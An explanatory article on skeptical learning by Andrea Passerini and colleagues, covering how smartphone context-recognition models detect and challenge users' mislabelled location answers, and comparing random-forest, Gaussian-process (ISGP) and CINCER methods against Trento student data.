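# Andrea Passerini and skeptical learning from unreliable human labels

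## Why should a machine doubt the people who teach it?

Skeptical learning is a form of machine learning in which a program asks a person for an answer and may then ask the same person to reconsider it. Andrea Passerini, a computer scientist at the University of Trento in Italy, developed it with Fausto Giunchiglia, Stefano Teso, Andrea Bontempelli, Wanyi Zhang and Mattia Zeni in a series of papers from 2019 onwards. Their main application is a smartphone that learns where its owner is and what she is doing.

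*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a phone assistant that tells its user to take her insulin. To do so at a useful moment, the assistant has to detect that she is at home, eating cake, alone. It has only sensor readings, such as GPS coordinates and nearby Bluetooth devices, which don't show which building is her home. Because home is a different building for every user, the program has to ask her for both the label and the place it applies to. It also has to keep asking, because she will visit new places and take up new activities. If she taps "university" while sitting in her kitchen, an ordinary learning program stores the answer as fact.

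### Learning from a stream of answers

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers and fits a model, a rule that predicts the answers for new examples. Here each example is half an hour of phone data, summarized as a list of numbers, and its label is the user's answer, such as "home". The examples arrive one at a time, so nobody can clean the whole data set before training starts.

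In round t the program receives an example x_t and computes a prediction ŷ_t. It may then ask the user for the example's label, a request called a labelling query. The user returns a label ỹ_t, which may differ from the true label y_t. Label noise is the share of labels for which ỹ_t ≠ y_t. The program should learn to predict future examples well while asking as few questions as possible, since each one interrupts the user.

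Most models also give each prediction a confidence score, which should match how often predictions with that score are correct. A model that is right 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence is overconfident. In skeptical learning, low confidence is a reason to send the user a labelling query, and high confidence in a prediction that contradicts her label is a reason to send a challenge, the follow-up question that asks her to reconsider.

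The papers report their models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision with recall. If a model predicts "home" ten times and is right eight times, its precision is 0.8. If the user was at home for sixteen half-hours, the model found half of them, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), or about 0.62 here. Accuracy would be a poor guide because people spend so much time at home that a program could score well by always predicting "home".

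### The case for treating feedback as fallible

Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* that machine learning usually gets its labels from experts in the subject, whereas a phone gets them from an ordinary user and asks her continuously. If the phone asks one question every half hour, it interrupts her thirty times over fifteen waking hours.

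Survey researchers divide answering into four steps: a person understands the question, retrieves the relevant facts from memory, forms a judgement and picks an answer. *What Impacts the Quality of the User Answers* (Bison, Zhao and Giunchiglia, 2024) applies this model to phone questionnaires. Errors occur at every step. Even a question as easy as "Where are you?" can depend on memory, because people often answer late. In a study of 158 Trento students, Bison and colleagues found that half the answers came more than 20 minutes after the notification, and the app accepted answers for up to twelve hours. Unanswered questions pile up, and the user then answers them all in one sitting. *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso et al., 2025), a later field study without Passerini, adds inattention, misunderstood questions and the wish to give a socially acceptable answer to the causes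 of error. Talk slides on the group's 2021 method, *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example based Explanations*, also mention unwillingness to report.

Wrong labels make any model worse. In an interactive system they also lead to worse questions, because the program uses its own confidence to decide what to ask next. If a user has labelled her kitchen "university" several times, readings from the kitchen look ambiguous, and the program wastes queries on a place it should already have learned. If she has answered "home" from the bus a few times in a row out of habit, the model may become so sure that the bus is home that the program stops asking about it, and no new label arrives to correct the mistake. Bontempelli and colleagues (2020) warn of both effects, under-confidence and over-confidence, and also warn that a mistaken answer can add a class that does not exist. Teso, Bontempelli and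 colleagues (2021) point out in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* that a wrong label which gets past the check stays in the training data and harms the model. That same model then has to check the next label.

The usual remedy for careless annotators is to have more people label each item. *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022), a conference paper on labelling in companies, describes several labellers per item as the norm and majority vote as the common way to settle their conflicts. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting doesn't help when the labellers are strangers who can't know the answer, such as which flat belongs to the insulin user. Even two people in the same room can need different labels. Bontempelli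 and colleagues note in the 2025 study that during a lecture the professor is speaking while the student is listening.

Other methods keep the labels as they are and use a model that is less affected by the wrong ones. Random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, are a standard choice, and the first skeptical learner used them. Zhang, in *Personal Context Recognition via Skeptical Learning*, a summary of her doctoral research, objects that existing methods tolerate only a small fraction of wrong labels. Another option is to discard suspicious examples. This does little harm when data are plentiful, but a single user produces at most 48 half-hours a day, and the examples that a model flags early on often come from new places, where more data would help it most. Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, discuss a rival approach, reputation systems, which score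 each contributor or device for trustworthiness. When there is only one contributor, a low score shows that her labels are unreliable but doesn't identify the wrong ones or supply the right ones.

Unlike these methods, skeptical learning goes back to the person who gave the answer, because it assumes she knows the right label and merely failed to give it. In the 2020 paper, Bontempelli and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is cooperative and that most noise comes from temporary inattention, so their program accepts her second answer without dispute.

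This is surely right for a slip of the thumb, but it looks weaker for the other causes on the list. A user who has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, and one who gave a flattering answer had a reason for it. If a user was wrong because she answered late, the challenge reaches her even later, although the suggested label may jog her memory. How much skeptical learning can help therefore depends on the mix of causes as well as the number of errors, and there is much better evidence on the number than on the mix.

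### How often the Trento students were wrong

The main figures come from an experiment at the University of Trento on students' habits and academic performance, which Zhang and colleagues describe in most detail. The researchers started with 312 students and selected 72 who were willing to share personal data, were attending classes and owned a phone that could run the collection app, i-Log. For one week the app asked them every half hour what they were doing, where they were and who was with them. Students who were travelling reported their means of transport instead of a place. The app continued to collect sensor data for a second week. The students answered 17,207 of the 27,111 questions, or 63%. The error rates below therefore cover only the questions that students answered, and these students had agreed to take part in an intrusive study.

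To count mistakes, the researchers needed a ground truth, a set of labels to treat as correct. They looked only at location and transport. For "university" they used maps of the university's buildings. For "home" they used a clustering algorithm to group the coordinates from which a student had answered "home", then chose the cluster where the student spent most of the night. Google's movement records, which 32 of the 72 students agreed to share, showed whether someone was walking, cycling or in a vehicle. They labelled everything else "other location".

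By this standard, only 21.6% of the students had at most 10% wrong labels. Another 51.4% had between 10% and 25%, and 27.0% had 25% or more. Zhang and colleagues write that the result exceeded their initial expectations.

These numbers depend on an imperfect ground truth. The researchers wanted one independent of the students' answers, but did not quite get it for "home", since the clusters consist of places that the students themselves had labelled. The procedure also allows only one home per student, though some may have both a rented room in Trento and a family house elsewhere. The clustering distance was about 108 metres, the average accuracy of the location readings, so a bar across the street can count as home. For the 40 students who shared no Google data, the researchers had nothing to confirm a truthful answer of "by bus".

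The three published percentages cannot be shares of 72 people. They fit 8, 19 and 10 students out of 37, and no other group size up to 72 produces all three, but the paper does not report how many students were counted or why the others were left out. The movement figures are also odd. According to the ground truth in the test data, the most accurate group of students was moving about 9% of the time, the middle group 28%, and the least accurate group 50%. Perhaps the students who travel most are also the worst at reporting it. But 50% is a lot for a student, and a half-hour at the university that includes a walk between two buildings could fairly carry either label. Some of the answers counted as human error in the table may reflect disagreement about what the question meant.

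Bison and colleagues checked an answer that seems almost impossible to get wrong. When students said they were at home, the researchers compared the phone's position with the known address and counted any distance above 50 metres as a mistake. They found 730 errors in 7,624 answers, or 9.6%. However, the study accepted GPS readings with an accuracy of up to 100 metres, so a student who was at home could be counted as wrong. The two-homes problem also arose again, and the researchers had to drop everyone who moved between student lodgings and their parents' home during the study, because they lacked the parents' addresses. Still, wrong answers came after 43 minutes on average, compared with 38 for right ones. GPS faults are unlikely to depend on how long a student takes to reply, so they probably don't explain all the errors. The gap is small, so lateness can account for only a modest part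 of the errors.

Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that nearly all of users' labels are correct. They do not establish what share is correct, and the published figure for the least accurate students could be quite inaccurate.

Professional and expert annotators also mislabel text. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) took 160 examples from each of four data sets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. Four language models relabelled the examples, and wherever their pooled verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the case again without seeing either answer. They found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the data set, not counting any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators. With corrected labels, language models scored up to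 15% higher, while a smaller model trained on uncorrected labels from the same data sets fell from second place to eighth among nine. When the models' pooled confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the labels they disputed were human errors. Skeptical learning also uses confident disagreement as a signal, though Nahum and colleagues took the disputed cases to experts rather than back to the original annotators. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and judging cases for their own study may have biased the researchers. In *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2025) blame poor crowdsourced labels for weak predictions of how people behave in conversation, and they feed signs of annotator fatigue and speeding into their model.

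### What Passerini says about people and machines

Passerini's public statements on the subject mostly concern TANGO, a European research project that he coordinates. According to a University of Trento press release, *AI* (2023), it is an €8 million project with 21 partner organisations in nine countries and trials in maternity care, surgery, bank lending and public policy. In the release, Passerini calls "a deep mutual understanding between humans and machines" essential for effective AI systems. The university adds in its own words that people and machines should share values, goals and beliefs. Passerini returns to the theme in *It takes two to TANGO* (2025), the abstract for a talk in Padua that the organisers postponed. He writes that only such understanding lets humans and machines achieve far better results together than each would alone.

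His fullest account is a July 2025 interview in *Beyond the black box* (Passerini, 2025). He says AI "should be a support, an ally, not a substitute". He worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine blindly, especially among non-experts. He also worries that people's critical sense weakens when they delegate too much. In his view, language models make this worse because they can explain a wrong output convincingly. He proposes joint decisions in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses.

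The interview, talk abstract and press release do not mention skeptical learning. The nearest link in TANGO itself is in the project's official report, CORDIS's *It takes two to tango*, which lists interactive learning systems that take in human corrections, though there the person corrects the machine. *Lifelong Personal Context Recognition* (Bontempelli, Rodas Britez et al., 2022), which Passerini wrote with seven colleagues, comes closer. It describes AI systems that live in "lifelong symbiosis" with one person and must understand her situation at every moment.

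A reader may well infer that skeptical learning is the half of the partnership Passerini has in mind in which the machine makes up for human lapses, but he does not draw that connection in these statements. He also does not address the difficulty that, when the two ideas are combined, users prone to automation bias are the most likely to give in when the machine challenges a correct label.

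## How did the first skeptical learner decide when to contradict a user?

Zeni and colleagues published the first skeptical learner in 2019. Zhang, Passerini and Giunchiglia presented it again in *Dealing with Mislabeling via Interactive Machine Learning* (2020), and Zhang and colleagues published the final version in 2022. In every version, the program assumes that both it and the user can be wrong, and it keeps a track record for each of them on each label. The user's record for "home" is the share of her past "home" answers that matched the label the program finally accepted. The program computes its own record in the same way. At the start, the user's record is 1 for every label and the program's is 0.

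### From accepting every answer to rarely asking

The program passes through three modes. A single threshold, θ (theta), controls both when it switches modes and when it challenges the user. Zhang and colleagues set θ to 0.2.

In train mode the program asks for a label every half hour and accepts whatever the user answers, as an ordinary supervised learner would. It also makes its own prediction each time to build a track record. It leaves train mode when its confidence has been high enough to challenge the user on more than a fifth of the examples so far.

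In refine mode, the program still asks the user a question every half hour, but it also compares each answer with its own prediction and challenges some of the answers that conflict. The mode ends once the program has a confidence of 0.2 or lower on fewer than a fifth of the examples. In a finished product, Zhang and colleagues would let the user decide when to move on, because she has to put up with the questions.

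Regime mode runs indefinitely. The program makes predictions and asks the user only when its confidence is 0.2 or less. The question includes the program's prediction, and the program can still challenge the user's reply.

### Random forests and a hierarchy of labels

The learner makes its predictions with random forests. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of simple tests on its data, such as whether the phone moved more than 500 metres or detected a certain Wi-Fi network. A random forest trains many such trees on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. A few wrong labels will cause errors in some of the trees but seldom in most of them. Zhang and colleagues chose forests to test whether challenging the user improves a model that already tolerates wrong labels.

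In Zhang's doctoral thesis on the method, *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors* (2022), the inputs for each half-hour are up to 122 numbers, including the distance travelled, the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices in range, how long the screen was on and how long each type of app was running.

The 2022 version arranges several forests in a hierarchy. The top forest predicts home, university, other location or on the move. If it predicts "on the move", another forest predicts a category such as "on foot" or "in a vehicle", and if that is "in a vehicle", a further forest predicts which vehicle. The hierarchy comes from prior knowledge that the researchers supplied, a small extract from a database of more than 100,000 concepts and several million links between specific concepts and general ones.

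The same hierarchy determines what counts as a disagreement. If the user answers "vehicle" and the program predicts "bus", the two labels are compatible, because a bus is a vehicle. The program accepts the more general label and counts both answers as correct. If she answers "on foot" and it predicts "train", they conflict. The program can't compare its scores for these two labels directly, because its score for "train" comes from the forest that chooses among vehicles and shows only how likely a train is if she is in a vehicle. So it moves up the hierarchy to where the two answers branch. "In a vehicle" and "on foot" are both ways of being on the move, so the program compares those two labels.

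### The rule for a challenge

Let p be the program's track record for its own label, s the forest's score for that label on this example, and u the user's track record for her label. The program challenges her when

p × s > θ × u.

Suppose a user answers "home" and the program predicts "university". The program has been right on 60% of its "university" predictions, and the forest gives this one a score of 0.7, so its confidence is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The user's record for "home" is 0.9, and the program challenges her because its confidence is above the threshold of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Earlier, the program might have been right on only 20% of its "university" predictions, and the score might have been 0.5. Its confidence would then be 0.10, too low for a challenge, so it would accept her answer and retrain on it.

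A θ of 0.2 is very low. The top forest has four options and its scores add up to one, so the winning option always scores at least 0.25. If the user's record is 0.9, a program whose record for its own label is above 0.72 will therefore challenge the user in every conflict at this level, even when the forest scores the four options almost equally. Zhang and colleagues call 0.2 a reasonable trade-off between accurate training and user effort, but they report no results for other values.

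The low bar for contradicting a user is less worrying because the program can't overrule her, only ask again. The user may repeat her answer, accept the program's suggestion or give a third label. Zhang and colleagues expect many people to pick a broader label because they don't remember the details. The program then accepts her second answer as the truth, even if it is the same as the first. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the user is cooperative, and they want the system to support her rather than replace her. The thesis mentions other possible arbiters, including friends, people nearby or a trusted algorithm.

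Under this rule, a user's track record depends on how firmly she defends her answers as well as on how accurate they are. When she insists on an answer, the program counts her as right and itself as wrong. A user who always insists therefore keeps a perfect record however many mistakes she makes, and the program challenges her less and less often. A user who always gives in lowers her own record and raises the program's, so it challenges her more often.

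### Does challenging help?

Zhang and colleagues tested skeptical learning on the Trento students' data and grouped the students by their share of wrong labels. They compared it with a program that never challenges the user, one that challenges every answer, and one that discards every example on which it and the user disagree. They used the last 15% of each student's data as the test set.

Skeptical learning had a higher F1 score than never challenging in all three groups of students, and discarding conflicts had the lowest score in all three. The advantage over never challenging was modest for the most accurate students and reached 0.20 for those with more than 25% wrong labels. Skeptical learning made 13% as many challenges as the always-challenging program in the most accurate group and 23% as many in the least accurate one.

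Zhang and colleagues also published the top forest's final predictions. Adding up the correct ones gives the share of half-hours that each program classified correctly:

| Students' wrong labels | Never challenge | Skeptical learning | Always challenge | Discard conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 63% | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% to 25% | 56% | 63% | 83% | 27% |
| More than 25% | 34% | 45% | 86% | 19% |

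The gains came from the labels that students used least. In the middle group, correct predictions of "on the move" rose from 2.6% of all half-hours to 11.0% when the program could challenge their answers, and those of "other location" rose from 1.5% to 5.7%. Correct predictions of "home" fell from 37.0% to 31.9%, and those of "university" from 15.0% to 14.5%. The pattern was the same for the least accurate students. They tended to answer "home" or "university" wherever they were, and a program that never questions them learns to predict those same labels.

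According to the paper, skeptical learning gets reasonably close to the always-challenging program after enough rounds. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the least accurate students, where skeptical learning scored 45% and the always-challenging program scored 86%. A program that always guessed "on the move" would have scored 50% in that group, if the ground truth correctly records how much those students travelled.

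It is also unclear how well the rule picks its challenges. In the most accurate group, the program made 13% of the possible challenges and closed about 11% of the gap between never and always challenging. In the least accurate group, it made 23% and closed about 21%. Random challenges might have done about as well if accuracy rises in proportion to the number of answers checked, but it may not, and the F1 scores could show more improvement per challenge. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a program that challenges equally often but at random, which would have settled the question.

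The version that discards conflicts may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers built it. Once train mode is over, the published algorithm retrains only after a conflict, and agreement only updates the track records. A version that discards conflicts therefore has little or nothing left to learn from. A fairer comparison would have used a version that kept training on the answers both sides agreed on.

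### The simulated user

A more serious weakness of all these results is that a simulated user answered the challenges. The students had supplied their data before the test, so nobody could question them. The simulated user always gave the ground truth, which real users can't always do, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on how much skeptical learning helps.

The same ground truth also decided which predictions were correct. Wherever it was wrong, the simulated user taught the program the mistake, and the test then counted it as correct. In the 2019 set-up that the thesis describes, the inputs included the distance to the place where the phone spent the night, which is close to how the ground truth defined home. The program never saw the ground truth directly, but this distance gave it an unusually good clue to what the simulated user would answer.

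In an experiment in Zhang's thesis, challenging the students made the predictions worse when the test used their own labels in place of the ground truth. Zhang concludes that challenges are pointless if the aim is to adapt to a user's own view of her situation. This matters because personal context is supposed to be in the user's own terms. If a student calls her boyfriend's flat "home" and the program challenges the label, it is disputing her choice of word.

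### Four kinds of user

The 2019 experiments focused on the 42 students with more than 20% wrong labels, where skeptical learning could help most. With three possible labels (home, university and others), the average F1 score rose from 0.38 to 0.51. With the thirteen original location labels grouped under those three, it rose from 0.26 to 0.34. In most of the challenges, the simulated user agreed with the program. Skeptical learning also did better in a smaller test on means of transport, with 31 students and about 15 labelled journeys each, though the advantage was less clear.

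The averages hide large differences among the students, and the researchers found four common patterns. The thesis illustrates each pattern with one person but gives no count of the students who fit it.

With the reliable user, the most accurate of the four, skeptical learning and ordinary learning perform about equally well. The program seldom challenges her, and when it does, she is usually right. But she moves around so much, and uses so many different labels, that the program never leaves refine mode and asks her a question every half hour throughout the experiment.

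The inattentive user benefits most. Her early answers are often wrong but follow no pattern, so the forest has trouble learning her mistakes. If she labels a place correctly some of the time, the program can become confident enough to challenge her wrong answers about it.

The predictable user also gives many wrong labels, but she gives them consistently. After about 20 answers the program predicts her labels very well, mistakes included. It begins to challenge her only much later, and after about 190 answers (more than six days at one answer per waking half-hour) it predicts the ground truth better than it predicts her labels. It is a little puzzling that the challenges ever start, since a program that has learned her habits should agree with her. Perhaps a few chance disagreements brought in true labels, which then led to more disagreements. This success depends heavily on the simulated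 user, because a real person with such fixed habits may well repeat her answer when challenged.

The method fails completely with the tricky user ("tricksy" in the thesis). She reports being at home much more often than she is, and so consistently that the program learns the false pattern and hardly ever challenges her. Zhang points out that GPS data would have exposed her, because her "home" was in too many places. The researchers were using that check to build the ground truth, so they withheld it from the program, but Zhang expects a real system to include it.

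The program can also fail without such a user. After a long run of identical labels, the forest sometimes predicted that label for everything, with very high confidence. The program then switched to regime mode and stopped querying the user. For one student, it ended up with an F1 score of 0.12, compared with 0.96 for the best-modelled student. Zhang suggests starting the training in a smarter way to fix this.

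## What did Gaussian processes change?

Bontempelli and colleagues redesigned skeptical learning in 2020, mainly because the random forest was overconfident. They replaced the forests with Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows the further an input lies from the training data. They called the new method Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes, or ISGP.

The tests in a decision tree divide the space of possible sensor readings into boxes. The tree scores a label by the share of training examples in the box that carry it, so every reading in a box gets the same score. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* that the outermost boxes extend without limit, so they include everything beyond the training data. Suppose a forest is trained on a student's map coordinates, all recorded either at her home in the west of Trento or at the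 university, further east. When she spends a weekend in Milan, well over 100 kilometres to the west, most trees will put her in the same box as her home. The forest will then predict "home" about as confidently as when she is there.

As a result, a forest-based learner in regime mode may never ask about Milan, because it asks only when its confidence is low. If it does ask, it is likely to contradict her correct answer, even if her past answers were mostly right, because the old rule allows challenges so easily. Bontempelli and colleagues also object to the three modes. Train mode collects plenty of labels, but people keep visiting new places long after it has ended. θ is also hard to choose, since nobody can replay a user's month with a different setting.

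### Interactive classification in the wild

Bontempelli and colleagues call their problem interactive classification in the wild. The program still learns from a stream of noisy labels, but now the set of classes also grows. In each round, the program can only predict a label it has already seen, while the user may answer with a new one. When a user first visits a gym, the program's prediction is bound to be wrong, so it matters whether the program asks her for a label.

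They simplify the problem by assuming that old classes stay valid, so the user's home remains her home. They also distinguish it from open recognition, in which a program such as a face recogniser must detect on its own that an input belongs to no known class. Here the user names the new class when the program asks. But her answer may be a mistake, so the program can't be sure whether she is in a new place or has mislabelled an old one.

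### How a Gaussian process predicts a label

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Bontempelli's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Alignment for Context Recognition in the Wild* (2024), illustrates it with ten curves drawn at random. With no data, the curves vary around zero. After one observation, they all pass through that point and spread out on either side. At any input, the average of all possible curves is the prediction, μ, and their spread is its standard deviation, σ.

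A function called the kernel determines how fast the curves fan out. It measures the similarity k between two inputs, and a common choice is

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. Take one training example with the value 1 and ignore noise. The prediction at distance d is then μ = k, with σ = √(1 − k²). If ℓ is 2, an input two units away has a μ of 0.61 and a σ of 0.80. Six units away, μ is 0.01 and σ is almost exactly 1, which is where both would be without any data.

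With many examples, the formulas are

μ(x) = **k**ᵀ Γ **y** and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ Γ **k** + ρ².

Here **k** lists the similarities between x and each past example, and **y** lists the past examples' values. The matrix Γ is (K + ρ²I)⁻¹, where K holds the similarities among the past examples, I is the identity matrix and ρ allows for noise.

These formulas predict a number, but the phone has to predict a label. ISGP uses a solution from *I Want To Know More*, a paper by Lütz, Rodner and Denzler on recognising objects in images. It runs one Gaussian process for each label. The "home" process gives the value 1 to every example labelled "home" and 0 to all others. ISGP then predicts the label whose process gives the highest μ. Since **y** does not appear in the formula for σ, all the processes share σ and the matrix Γ. Adding a new label such as "gym" therefore takes little more than a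 new list of zeros and ones.

The shared σ has a drawback. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data, which more data reduces, from uncertainty caused by noise, which more data does not reduce. ISGP's σ reflects how many examples are nearby and how close they are, so it is just as small where their labels contradict one another as where they agree.

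### When ISGP asks and when it challenges

ISGP has no modes. In every round, it sends the user a labelling query with probability

1 − Φ(μ/σ),

where μ belongs to the predicted label and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If her answer matches the prediction, the program accepts it. If not, it challenges her with probability

Φ(δ/σ),

where δ is the mean of the predicted label minus the mean of the label she gave. Her reply is final, as in the earlier method, and the program adds the example to its training data.

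Suppose the program predicts "home" and the user, if asked, answers "university". The numbers below are invented, but they follow the two rules.

| | Near known data | Far from known data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for "home" | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Mean for "university" | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| σ | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance of asking | 1% | 47% |
| Chance of challenging "university" | 95% | 52% |

In a familiar place, the program rarely asks the user for a label, but it will almost certainly question an answer that contradicts what it has learned. In Milan, it asks about half the time and is unsure whether the reply is correct.

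Bontempelli and colleagues made both decisions random draws to keep the program from relying too much on its model, especially in the first rounds. The random draw means the program eventually asks about a place even when its model is wrongly confident there, which a fixed cut-off would prevent. A 1% chance of asking works out to roughly one question for every two full days she spends there.

The formulas have some consequences that the paper does not discuss. The predicted label always has the highest mean, so δ is never negative, and the program challenges every disagreement at least half the time. This holds even in a completely new place, where the program has no evidence against the user's label and the user is probably right. The paper has no separate rule for a label the program has never seen. The formula gives the label "gym" a mean of zero until an example carries it, so a user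 who correctly introduces it is challenged at least half the time. Far from the data, the chance that the program asks for a label levels off at about 50%. A program that asked more and challenged less in new places would seem preferable.

ISGP also keeps no record of the user's past performance. Bontempelli and colleagues present this as a simplification, since the Gaussian processes provide the confidence in her label. But they criticised the forest for challenging people regardless of their past performance, which affects ISGP's rule only through the labels already in its training data.

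A more serious problem occurs where labels conflict. Suppose a user in a campus café has answered "bar" half the time and "university" the other half. Both means are then around 0.5, and after many visits σ might be 0.1. The chance that the program asks the user is 1 − Φ(5), about three in ten million, although its prediction is no better than a coin toss. Lütz and colleagues gave examples outside a class the value −1 instead of 0. On that scale the café's means would be around zero, and under the same rule the program would ask half the time.

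Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for asking considers only the predicted label. They suggest replacing Φ(μ/σ) with a score that combines the probabilities of all the labels. That would fix the café case, but it would make the program ask too often elsewhere. With three labels, if the program is certain of one and the other two have means of zero, the combined score is only about 0.45, so the program would ask more than half the time.

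The rule for challenges compares two labels by treating their processes as independent, an assumption the paper calls "admittedly strong". The processes are not independent, because an example labelled "home" is by construction not labelled "university". Even if they were, the rule would be slightly off. The difference between two independent quantities with the same standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of √2σ, which would lower the 95% in the table to 88%. If the two scores moved in exactly opposite directions, the figure would be 80%. ISGP therefore challenges somewhat too often, though not enough to change its overall behaviour.

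### Artificial data with 10% and 40% noise

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ISGP on two-dimensional points in six overlapping clusters, one for each class. A simulated user gave the wrong label either 10% or 40% of the time. The points arrived either in random order or one cluster after another, which imitates a user who keeps discovering new places. They compared ISGP with the random-forest version of skeptical learning and two Gaussian process learners, one that never challenged the user and one that always did.

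This simulated user was more realistic than the one in the 2019 tests, who always answered challenges correctly. When challenged about a wrong label, the new user was wrong again 10% or 40% of the time, the same rate as for first answers. Even a program that challenges every answer therefore leaves 16% of the labels wrong in the noisier test (0.4 × 0.4) and 1% in the other. The results with the 2019 user were much the same.

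However, the new simulated user never abandons a correct label when challenged, as real people may. In the simulation, an unnecessary challenge therefore only adds one question, which favors a method that challenges the user in at least half of all disagreements.

The forest's results depend heavily on θ, so the researchers tuned one version to match ISGP's F1 score and another to match its number of questions. The forest did better than ISGP, by about 5%, only when noise was low and the points came in random order. In the other conditions, the version tuned to match the F1 score asked for nearly every label, and the version with a limited number of questions soon became overconfident and stopped asking. It did worst when the clusters arrived one by one, because it had grown confident after seeing little more than the first cluster.

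ISGP performed consistently in all conditions. At 10% noise, its F1 score was almost the same as that of the learner that always challenged, and at 40% it was close. It always beat the learner that never challenged, while asking only 10 to 20 extra questions.

The noisier test is less severe than it sounds. Bontempelli and colleagues call 40% very high because learning becomes impossible at 50% when there are two classes. With six classes and errors spread evenly, the true label is still given 60% of the time and each wrong one only 8%. The Trento students' mistakes were far from evenly spread. The results also don't show that Gaussian processes caused all of the improvement. ISGP differs from its predecessor in its model, its rules for asking and challenging, and its lack of modes. The researchers did not test a forest with ISGP's random draws, so the effect of the new rules alone is unknown.

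In this test the researchers set ρ, the allowance for noise, to 10⁻⁸. This is puzzling because the processes then fit every training label almost exactly, including the wrong ones that got past the check. For the students' data, they added a separate noise term to the kernel.

### The students' data again

The second test used the Trento students' phone data, with the same three location labels and ground truth as in 2019. This time the researchers tuned the forest only to match ISGP's number of questions, because a forest tuned to match ISGP's F1 score again requested more and more labels.

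ISGP's F1 score fell between that of a Gaussian process learner that never challenged labels and that of one that always did. ISGP made only about 15 challenges. It kept improving until about round 200, while the forest stopped improving after about 70 rounds. Bontempelli and colleagues attribute the forest's plateau to overconfidence, which is supported by how few new labels it requested.

Most people would accept fifteen challenges in a week or so. There are so few partly because ISGP can only challenge labels it has requested, and it seldom requests them for places it can already predict confidently. This spares the user effort, but it also means the method corrects few labels in the situations where it can best detect mistakes.

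The test shows little about how ISGP handles new classes. The only labels are home, university and "others" for everywhere else, so a student will probably have used all three within a day or two. The evidence that ISGP can handle a growing set of classes comes from the artificial clusters.

The guarantee against overconfidence is also limited to inputs far from the training data, so it does not help when the user repeats a mistake in a familiar place. The tricky user from the earlier experiments would probably defeat ISGP too.

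### Running for months

The old method rebuilt its forest from scratch after every new label. A Gaussian process would normally be even less suited to a growing data set, because computing Γ requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each example. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the examples makes it take eight times as long.

ISGP avoids this with the incremental updates of Lütz and colleagues. A new example changes only one row and one column of the similarity matrix, so ISGP can calculate the new inverse from the old one with a standard formula from linear algebra. The computing time then grows with the square of the number of examples, so twice as many examples take four times as long. Because the formula is exact, the predictions are the same apart from rounding errors. Lütz and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 100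 times on a collection of images. In the 2020 experiments, ISGP trained much faster than the forest on both data sets, and it also cut prediction time by about 70% on the students' data.

Bontempelli and colleagues conclude that ISGP can handle "weeks or months of interaction" without slowing down. Their experiment supports only the claim about weeks, because the students' data cover just two weeks. Over longer periods, storage becomes a problem as well as computing time. If a user answered thirty questions a day for a year, the matrix would have about 120 million entries. They name approximations that could reduce the time and storage needed, but say that lifelong learning will require other techniques.

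The assumption that old classes stay valid also becomes less safe the longer the program runs. If the user moves out and a friend takes over her flat, dozens of old examples still label that address "home". When she visits and answers "friend's flat", the new example is close to the old ones, so the program will challenge her correct answer almost every time until enough new examples have accumulated. In his thesis, Bontempelli proposes discarding obsolete examples, and the update formula can remove an example with as little computation as it needs to add one. He also describes a separate method, TRCKD, that detects such changes and asks the user to help identify them.

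For the 2025 field study, Bontempelli and colleagues chose ISGP over the forest but changed how it interacted with users. During the first week, it accepted every answer, which resembles the old train mode. After that, it held its challenges until seven in the evening and sent them together to reduce interruptions.

ISGP also drops the hierarchy of labels and treats any two different labels as a conflict, even "vehicle" and "bus". *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (Teso and Vergari, 2022) proposes a class of models called CRISPs that extends skeptical learning to several interdependent labels at once, including labels in a hierarchy. This position paper proves which calculations CRISPs can do efficiently and leaves experiments to future work.

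## What happens when the machine's suspicion is wrong?

A program can challenge a correct label because it learned from wrong ones, because its user's life or vocabulary has changed, or because it predicts badly. In the 2019 and 2020 methods, the user can insist on her answer, but she can't see why the program challenged it or fix the cause of the program's mistake.

### Bad labels from the past

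Suppose a student's gym is next to the university, and on her first few visits she answered "university" out of habit. The program had no grounds for a challenge, so it stored the labels. When she later answers "gym", it predicts "university" and challenges her. She insists, so the program stores one correct label, but the old wrong ones stay in the training data and will probably cause another challenge. In their talk slides, Teso and colleagues call such a machine "skeptical for the wrong reasons" and trace the problem to the user's past mistakes, "or lies".

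Their remedy is CINCER, which they presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It works with neural networks and similar models that give every label a probability. For each new example, it computes the margin

μ = P(ŷ | x) − P(ỹ | x),

the probability of the predicted label minus that of the label the user gave. If the model gives "university" a probability of 0.7 and "gym" 0.1, the margin is 0.6. Teso and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 in their experiments, so CINCER would challenge the student here.

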